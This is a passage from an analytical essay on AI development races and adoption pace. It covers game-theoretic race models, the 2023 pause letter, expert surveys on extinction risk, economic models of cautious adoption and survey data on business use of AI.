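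John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They agreed that Joy saw the technological "juggernaut" clearly, but thought he had overlooked everything that steers it. Futurists in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours then greatly slowed nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable in 1999, but a year later their makers faced boycotts and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy.

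They have been right about nanotechnology so far. Joy thought the breakthrough to self-copying molecular machines was quite likely within twenty years, and it did not happen. They did much worse on AI, writing that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, a claim that is now outdated.

Their best point was that warnings are one of the controls. They described the predictions of Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells as self-unfulfilling, because people who heard them took action. If so, some warnings that look like false alarms were successes. But the forces they listed work best on products the public can see. Neighbours can object to a reactor and shoppers can refuse a modified tomato, but a laboratory may finish a dangerous machine before any customer has had the chance to refuse it. Protest in one country also does little to slow down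 a rival in another, and if anything gives the rival a lead.

### The race as a game

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned this kind of rivalry into a game with an exact solution. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford issued it as a technical report, and the journal AI & Society printed a journal version in 2016. The rules are short:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
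- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

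If µ is large, ability mostly decides who wins, but if it is small, a mediocre team can win by cutting corners. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams, both know exactly how capable the other is, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5.

1. The leader would like complete safety, s = 1. If the other team accepts defeat, the leader is sure to succeed, which is worth 0.5 to the loser. But the loser could overtake by setting its own safety just under 0.8, and would then expect almost 0.8. It overtakes.
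2. So the leader tries 0.6. Accepting defeat is now worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, to the other team. Overtaking means a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4, so it still overtakes.
3. At 0.4, accepting defeat is worth 0.2, and overtaking is worth slightly less than 0.2. The other team gives up.

The leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The same reasoning works for any lead, Δ. A team that accepts defeat expects s(1 − e). A team that overtakes must go just below s − Δ, and that is also what it can expect to gain. It stays behind as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to

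s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. This is the highest level at which it still wins, and a lower one would add risk without any benefit.

Neither team in this game is careless, and both know the odds. With a lead of 0.2, the leader has an expected value of 0.4 and the loser 0.2. If both had been bound to complete safety, the leader would still have won, and the values would have been 1 and 0.5. The race is also a collective trap, because both teams would do two and a half times better with an agreement they could enforce, but without enforcement the agreement collapses at step 1.

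### More rivals, more enmity, more information

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived also give the average danger before anyone knows who will be ahead. With µ at 1, so that giving up all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in ability, the chance of disaster comes out as follows:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
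|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the danger because it makes losing worse, and a team that dreads losing will accept a smaller chance of success.

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster for two reasons. When capabilities are public, adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two, which is µ/(n + 1) for n teams. Going from two teams to five reduces it from µ/3 to µ/6, leaving the leader less room for precautions. When no team knows any capabilities, including its own, a team's recklessness matters only if that team wins. Each of five equal teams has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it is unlikely to face the results of its own corner-cutting, but cutting corners still improves its chance of winning.

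More competitors can make the race safer, however, if ability counts for much more than caution and each team knows only its own strength. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the risk of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

The effect of information surprised the authors. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, are always the safest, because each has to behave as though it were average. Once teams learn their positions, those that find they are weak or in a close race take risks. Further information can raise or lower the danger. In the table, at an enmity of 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, because some leaders discover that they are far enough ahead to be more careful. Emery-Xu,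 Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found the same two opposing effects in a later model of states racing for a dangerous military technology.

In 2013 it was reasonable to assume that AI teams knew neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that teams knew what money and people they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers who can try out each other's products are much closer to the case in which all teams know each other's capabilities.

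The remedies they suggested follow from the formulas. Teams could merge, share discoveries or build trust, and funders could favour kinds of research where cutting corners brings little advantage. Secrecy might help too, but it makes trust harder to build.

### Winner takes all, safety as a brake, a single round

Real developers do not play this game, and later work has changed most of its rules. Nearly all of that work is also theoretical. *To regulate or not* (2019) explained that it used its own model because there was not yet enough data on AI races to do anything else.

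One doubtful rule is that the winner takes everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to settle them, so a model in which the smallest lead decides everything probably overstates the danger. But a company that expects to sell AI for years alongside its competitors still has a reason to hurry. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in every round in proportion to their speed, and the unsafe teams are faster.

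Another assumption is that safety only slows a team down. A reader who discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, in *AI arms race*, objected that systems need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. This is a good objection, because customers will not pay for an assistant that ignores their instructions, which gives its developer a commercial reason to fix it. The developer has much less reason to look for a fault that would appear only in rare or distant circumstances, and a precipice is a fault of that kind. The assumption is therefore wrong about safety in general but closer to right about the work of finding such faults, which matters most here.

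The models also differ on whom a disaster harms. In the original model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In *To regulate or not*, the risk falls only on the developer who ignores safety, giving developers a stronger reason to be careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used a similar rule in a game for people and language models. An unsafe move advanced a company one and a half steps instead of one, but increased the chance that it would lose everything it had earned. The language models tended towards extreme policies, while people's choices varied more. An equilibrium in which every team reasons identically may therefore describe real people poorly, although players in a game have far less at stake than the head of an AI company.

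The most important change is to model the race over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances in the background at a fixed fraction of top speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

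Suppose that safety advances at half of top speed, that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and that the risk does not grow with the distance ahead. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by half of (2 − 1), or 0.5. When the risk of disaster per unit of time is below 0.5, both firms value that extra growth more than survival, and they race. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up profit growth of half of 2, or 1, so when the risk is above 1, even a firm facing a determined racer gains by holding back for a while. When the risk is between 0.5 and 1, either outcome can last. Both firms would prefer to go slowly, but neither will unless it expects the other to.

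So a more dangerous technology can produce a safer race. Risks in the lower range can still be large, because "low" means low compared with the profits. At a risk of 0.4, the two firms race, and their chance of getting through five units of time without a disaster is about 14%. The firms in the model do not care about harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms did.

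In a single round, knowing a rival's strength mostly helps a team judge whether the contest is close, but when the race continues, it also lets the team see whether the rival is keeping its word. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. They suggest letting outside evaluators see unreleased systems. The older model implies that this would be dangerous, which could be true if the firms have no agreement to keep and only want to know how close the race is.

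### How bad the disaster has to be

Enmity in the original model measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, rather than hatred, so a team that likes its rivals can have high enmity if it has little fear of disaster. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −9. Adding 9 to each value and dividing by 10 gives 1, 0.9 and 0 without changing any of the team's choices. Its enmity is the gap between winning and losing on this scale, which is 0.1. If two such teams' capabilities are public and µ is 1, they run about a 10% risk of disaster, even though both think a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that officials will reason in much the same way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

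Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) claimed in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that their model improves on that of Armstrong and colleagues by allowing the loss from a disaster to exceed the gain from victory. The conversion above shows that the older model already allowed this. The newer model does differ in that its two states can only race or pause, and the weaker one can win by luck. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

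Their formulas give two thresholds when the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is at the model's lower level. A state will join a rival's pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, but it will pause while its rival races only if that ratio is at least 8.9. If losing is only 70% as bad as a total defeat, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

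A large lead helps less than it does in the original game. With a lead of 0.3, the stronger state pauses whatever the other does. But racing raises the weaker state's chance of winning from about 5% to 18%, so it races unless it puts the catastrophe at 3.9 or more. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, were more hopeful about states in second place. In their model, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.

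*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reached the bleaker result that players race however large the catastrophe is. Each player suffers it no matter who causes it, so its size cancels out when they compare racing with holding back. This disagreement depends on whether holding back makes a disaster less likely. If a rival would cause it just as surely, restraint gains nothing. But if the danger comes mainly from the world's most advanced system, the leader can reduce it by slowing down, so the size of the catastrophe matters.

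Rivalry may not be the whole explanation, either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the contest between developers, and harm that falls on other people. A treaty between competitors addresses only the contest. A developer with no competitors could still be impatient and leave others to bear most of the damage, as General Motors did with leaded petrol.

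### What a warning can do

One credible test can break an information cascade, but it would not change the race in *Racing to the precipice*, where the teams already know the exact chance of disaster and take it into account. The leader in the worked example would not act differently if told it was running a 60% risk, because it chose that risk as its best option.

A warning can still affect a race if it changes what the racers believe. If evidence convinced both teams in that example that a disaster would be much worse than they had thought, enmity might fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader could then choose complete safety. Warning them again about a danger they already accept would not have this effect. Nor would convincing only the leader, because the other team's willingness to take risks forces the leader to reduce safety.

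In the range where mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, the racers mostly need information about what the other is doing. Two evenly matched states that consider catastrophe five times as bad as victory is good would both pause if each were sure the other would, and would both race otherwise. Another report on the dangers of AI would do little to change their decision, but an inspector who could show each state that the other had stopped might be enough to make both pause.

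## Calls to pause AI and models of how fast to adopt it, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 critics of the AI companies began asking for a halt that each company could verify the others were keeping. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Worry about AI, which had mostly been confined to specialists, became a public dispute.

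### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.

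The signatories' main argument was that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point developers might need independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now." To show that societies can stop pursuing a technology, they listed human cloning, eugenics and some dangerous research on viruses. The request was narrower than many people supposed. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking anyone to withdraw products already on sale or to stop AI research in general.

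More than 1,100 people signed the letter early on, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter a week after its date. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

A halt that can be verified is a suitable response to a race between AI developers, but the signatories had no inspectors to check compliance and no penalties for violations. Unlike Paul Berg and his colleagues, who called in 1974 for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in their own field, most of the signatories did not do the work they wanted to stop.

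A ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would also have held OpenAI, the leader, in place while its rivals caught up. In the *Racing to the precipice* model, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. If the six months had ended without agreed rules, the race might have restarted in a more dangerous state.

### Hofstadter's two warnings

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had long been a prominent sceptic about AI. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that only a generally intelligent program would beat everyone at chess, but in 1997 a machine that could do nothing but play chess beat the world champion. In an interview in mid-2023 he said some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to take far longer to rival people, and now feared they would soon be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond cockroaches.

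He had already told a meeting of Google researchers in 2014 that their work terrified him, because he dreaded finding out that simple methods could reproduce what he most admired in human minds. By 2023 he also feared for humanity's future, and he thought there was much less time.

An expert who publicly abandons the view that made him famous is probably not just following the crowd, so his change of mind is more informative than another signature on a letter. But many of the people who became alarmed in 2023 were reacting to the same few products, so their changes of mind were not independent evidence, even if they didn't copy one another.

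In a July 2023 essay for The Atlantic, Hofstadter also warned that it was "a deep mistake" to treat systems that had experienced nothing but text as reliable authorities on the world. He thought that if enough people made this mistake, it would undermine the idea of truth that society depends on. This warning is compatible with his first, since a machine can be both powerful and unreliable.

Hofstadter's premise has dated, because developers now also train models on images, sound and the results of the models' own actions. Experience of the world was also never quite the right test of whether to trust a system. A thermometer has none, and people trust it because somebody has checked it against other thermometers. His warning is strongest when people rely on an unchecked system because everyone else seems to.

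### Would you board the plane?

Just before GPT-4 came out, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk that The Singju Post has transcribed. Harris said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. He then asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing with everyone on board.

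Harris said companies were nevertheless rushing people onto this plane, which he and Raskin blamed on a race. They said any technology that confers power starts a race, no single player can stop it, and the race ends in tragedy without coordination. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) put the statistic first among the talk's main points.

Oddly, the speakers also said that they had not come to talk about an AI apocalypse. They were more concerned about automated scams, machine-written attacks on software and the collapse of trust. Their worry was lock-in: they wanted to deal with these harms before AI became entangled with society, as they thought social media had. The extinction figure drew attention, but it was not evidence for most of their later claims.

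### The survey behind the statistic

The number came from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at one of two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Each person received only some of the questions, to keep the survey short, and 162 people answered the one Harris used. It asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, so half of those 162 people gave at least that much.

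Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a larger survey from 2023 that repeated the question:

| What might cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Answers in 2022 | Median | Answers in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% |
| Advances in AI, for any reason | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% |
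| Advances in AI, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% |

The first two rows cannot both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI might destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the gap might be noise, because different people had answered each question. But the gap appeared again in a much larger sample, so it is more likely that naming a particular way for things to go wrong made disaster easier to imagine. Harris had used the question with the higher answer.

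People who repeated the figure left out or misstated its details, though anyone could have checked them on the survey's web page in a few minutes. MercatorNet's *Will AI end civilization?* retold the talk and wrongly said that all 738 experts had answered the question. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, found that the historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar mistake in the New York Times and that the physicist Max Tegmark left out "disempowerment" in Time.

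Sundin also made a mistake when he divided 162 by 4,271 and concluded that the question had a response rate of 4%, as if nearly everyone had declined to answer it. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts chose at random who would see each question. In 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. A random group of 162 is small but usable. If half of them gave 10% or more, the share among everyone who took the survey was probably between 42% and 58%.

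The people who did not respond to the survey at all are a bigger problem, since they made up 83% of those invited in 2022 and 85% in 2023. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. But the 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Many AI researchers evidently did see a serious chance of catastrophe. It is less certain how large they thought that chance was, because answers to such questions depend so much on the wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

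### Where the comparison fails

The plane analogy is right on one point, that a 10% chance of killing everyone would be an intolerable risk in any ordinary product. "Probably fine" is a terrible standard for something nobody can undo. If half of a plane's engineers said it had a 10% chance of killing everyone on board, a passenger would be foolish to board without asking questions.

But aircraft engineers can test parts and study crashes, while the researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist. Sundin compared this to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. That objection was stronger in 2023, before developers built much more capable systems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, a company that builds such systems, put the chance of human extinction within the next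 decade above 10%. However, he too lacks an equivalent of crash records to study.

The plane analogy also leaves out the benefits of the trip. Someone who would die without an operation in a distant city might reasonably accept a dangerous flight. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave an average probability of 24% to an extremely good long-run outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one. Researchers also disagreed about whether AI progress should slow down. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% preferred a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one, though about 70% wanted society to give more priority to safety research.

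The worst flaw in the comparison is that a passenger can stay at home, whereas if AI destroyed humanity, it would also kill the people who had refused to use it. Asking each person "would you board?" therefore suggests that people could avoid the danger through individual good sense, which contradicts the speakers' view that nobody can stop a race alone.

### Does talk of extinction help the companies?

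Some critics thought the pause letter focused on the wrong risks. Its first reference was to a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and the paper's other listed authors objected within days. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds made the products sound more impressive than they were and drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the world with synthetic text. The signatories had also mentioned propaganda, lost jobs and legal liability, but people remembered their language about minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

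Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists might have influenced the survey's questions. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that also funds campaigns about extinction. The journalist Nirit Weiss-Blatt said that some people in AI believed the focus on extinction came at the expense of other issues.

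Researchers seem to worry more about other things. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of the researchers in a later survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, and it did not make the top ten. This does not contradict the earlier results, because a researcher can worry more about other problems and still think there is a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same about economic inequality.

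In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, that tested whether worry about AI catastrophe reduces worry about immediate harms. People who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This weakens the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract the public. It leaves open whether lawmakers, who have limited time, neglect one problem when they take up the other.

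The charge that the warnings serve the companies is harder to test. Calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes its power, and strict licensing rules could keep out smaller rivals. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's remarks, made weeks before Anthropic was to sell shares to the public, as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. But Hubinger had also said that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which fits poorly with the marketing explanation. By contrast, General Motors kept the word "lead" off the pump when it was selling leaded gasoline. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. A warning can be both profitable and true, so finding a motive for it does not show whether anyone should slow down.

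### Waiting in order to learn

Economists took up the question of pace more directly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked whether it could ever make sense to adopt such a promising technology slowly. They assumed the following:

- Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster.
- The new one may or may not lead to a disaster. If it is going to, the disaster comes at a random time.
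- The damage grows with the technology's power, because the abilities that make it useful also make its misuse worse.
- After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.
- Society learns simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, there is a 10% chance each year that this becomes apparent. After ten years with no sign of disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after twenty years to about 3%.

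A sector should adopt once its immediate gain is larger than the expected cost of being caught by a disaster. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the outputs of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. μ is the chance that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The first term in the brackets is the old technology's lost output, and the second is the lasting damage in excess of the new technology's output.

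Suppose the new technology produces 25% more than the old one, which has stopped improving. The discount rate is 5%, and half the sectors caught by a disaster could not go back. With the probabilities above, a sector should adopt only if the damage would be less than these multiples of the new technology's output:

| Growth of the new technology | At the start | After ten years without a disaster |
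|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| 4% a year | 1.04 | 2.0 |

Acemoglu and Lensman found that, under fairly weak conditions, adoption should start slowly and speed up later. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

In the bottom row, surprisingly, the better technology should spread more slowly. A technology that grows faster will also do more damage if it goes wrong, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, society loses little by waiting a few years. If the model is right, AI's value is a reason to adopt it more slowly, contrary to the argument that it is too valuable to delay. This holds only when the possible damage is large and hard to reverse.

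The model gives less support to a six-month pause. In the example, waiting half a year lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to about 19%. A pause that short would be worthwhile only if people used it for research, as the signatories of the 2023 letter intended, and learned much faster than they would by waiting.

### Learning only through use

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenged the assumption that society learns by waiting, since some harms may not appear until people use the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, all of which are hard to measure in a laboratory. If nobody uses the technology, a year without reported harm is not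 evidence that it is safe.

Gans imagined a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the planner's chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. There is a 26% chance that it is harmful, and the planner values the second period 0.9 times as much as the first.

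1. In a single period, adoption is worth 1 − 0.26 × 4, or −0.04, so the planner would refuse.
2. With a second period and a technology that people can abandon, full adoption also reveals whether AI is safe. There is a 74% chance that it is, and the planner can then keep it, which adds 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.67. The total is 0.63, so the planner should adopt everywhere at once.
3. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is worth −0.08, because the planner would have to live with the damage in both periods. The best choice is to start with about 47% of the economy and expand if no harm appears, which is worth 0.12.
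4. If a perfect laboratory test could settle the matter during the first period, the planner should wait for the result. Waiting is worth 0.67 whether or not adoption is reversible.

So even for the same technology with the same odds, the best level of adoption can be full, partial or none, depending on how people learn about the harm and whether they can turn back. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is close to case 4, except that the information arrives gradually. Gans acknowledged that irreversibility gives the planner a reason for caution. In his June 2024 article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he proposed small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

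Gans's argument works best for harms that appear quickly and that people can repair. A school district that tries a chatbot in twenty schools may learn more in a year than a committee could by deliberating. But with leaded petrol, learning by use took decades. Full adoption can make a slow harm harder to find, because it leaves no unexposed people for comparison, whereas in his model wider use always makes detection more likely. And if the harm is a catastrophe, use may provide no clear evidence of it until it happens.

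In a later paper, Gans found that making companies liable for harm after it happens often works better than restricting them beforehand. The same difficulty limits this proposal, because liability depends on whether someone can prove the harm and whether the company can pay for it.

### A thousand firms

In both models, a planner who counts everyone's losses makes the decision, but in practice each firm decides for itself. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and each gains 1 by adopting a new system. Each adoption also adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which every firm would lose 20.

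A manager who calculates carefully will find that adopting adds 0.0001 × 20, or 0.002, to her firm's expected loss. The gain is 500 times as large, so she adopts. Her decision also adds 0.002 to the expected loss of each of the other 999 firms, or 1.998 in all, but her firm does not bear that loss. Every other manager makes the same calculation and adopts too. Once all the firms have adopted, the chance of disaster is 10%, and each firm has an expected loss of 2 against a gain of 1.

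This is a collective trap that can arise without copying, carelessness or rivalry. The question about the plane was flawed because a firm that refuses lowers the chance of a crash from 10% to 9.99%, gives up its gain and is still on board.

A better warning would hardly help. Even if the managers learned that each adoption was ten times as dangerous as they had thought, each firm's expected loss from its own choice would rise to only 0.02, and they would all still adopt. A charge of 1.998 on each adopter would work, because each firm would then pay for the risk it imposes on the others.

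Acemoglu and Lensman similarly concluded that firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too fast, and sometimes in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and adopt it early, even though the damage to democracy would be severe. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If governments cannot do this, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough.

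The result for the 1,000 firms depends on the numbers. If each firm gained 3 instead of 1, the managers would make the same choice for the same reason, but each firm would have an expected net gain of 1, and a ban would be a mistake.

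## Firms adopting AI because other firms do, 2025 and 2026

Unlike the thousand managers in that example, who knew exactly what their firms would gain by adopting AI, real managers mostly have to guess. One way is to look at what other firms are doing, but that is hard to judge because published figures for the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten.

### Why the counts differ

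Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. The bureau had been asking about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 it began asking about AI used in any business function (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The rate jumped to about 17% because the question had changed, not because firms had suddenly changed what they did.

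The rate has kept rising under the broader question. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the official data, puts it at 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026 and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November. The bureau changed the wording again between those dates. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the form now asks about "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, and notes that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9% of firms were then unsure whether they used it. Nobody has shown that the new name confused them, and 10% to 11% of firms were already unsure at the end of 2025.

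Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they count something else. Suppose an economy consists of 99 shops with five staff each and one company with 505, and only the company uses AI. Then 1% of firms have adopted AI, but about half of all workers work for a firm that has. If half of the company's staff use AI themselves, a survey of workers will find that about 25% use it. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), shows that firms with at least 250 staff make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and these firms are also the most likely to use AI.

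Commercial figures are also well above the Census Bureau's. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's comparison, describes two of them. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, counts the businesses in its own data that paid for an AI product in a given month. The consultancy McKinsey asked 1,719 people whether their organisations regularly used AI for anything, and 36% of those people worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. In Britain, the main figure from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) leaves out the smallest businesses.

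| What the survey counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| UK businesses with at least 10 staff that use AI | 35% | June 2026 | ONS |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | 56% | September 2026 | Benaich |
| US workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
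| People in McKinsey's survey whose organisation uses AI | nearly 90% | May and June 2026 | Benaich |

These distinctions are easily lost. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) stated that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, apparently relying on Ramp's data. A manager who reads this, or the McKinsey figure, may conclude that her firm is among the last to adopt AI, though most American firms still do not report using it. If she then adopts it to catch up, she is following far fewer firms than she thinks. Some firms may also be exaggerating their use of AI. Allen suspects that senior executives now feel pressure to say that their firms use it.

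### The dip of 2025

For a few weeks in 2025, large firms seemed to be retreating from AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms with more than 250 employees that used AI fell from a peak of 14% to 12% by late summer. In *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again*, Lichtenberg (2025) linked the fall to an MIT survey that had found 95% of generative AI pilots at large companies were failing and had set off a sell-off in technology shares.

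The dip was weak evidence. Allen's figures imply that about 440 firms of this size answered each survey, or about 2,600 across the six surveys in each average. Even with a perfectly random sample, chance could move such an average by more than a percentage point in either direction. The bureau changed its question that November, so the old series ends there.

Large firms' use, as measured by the broader question, rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, according to Willison. If these firms had been in an information cascade, a well-publicised report that most pilots were failing might have ended it. Either they had better reasons for using AI than the example of other firms, or they did not believe the report, or the stronger models that arrived in the following months outweighed it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

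### Investing before knowing

IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives around the world between February and April 2025. Of these, 64% said they invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value, because they are afraid of falling behind. The executives reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return, and only 16% had spread across the whole company.

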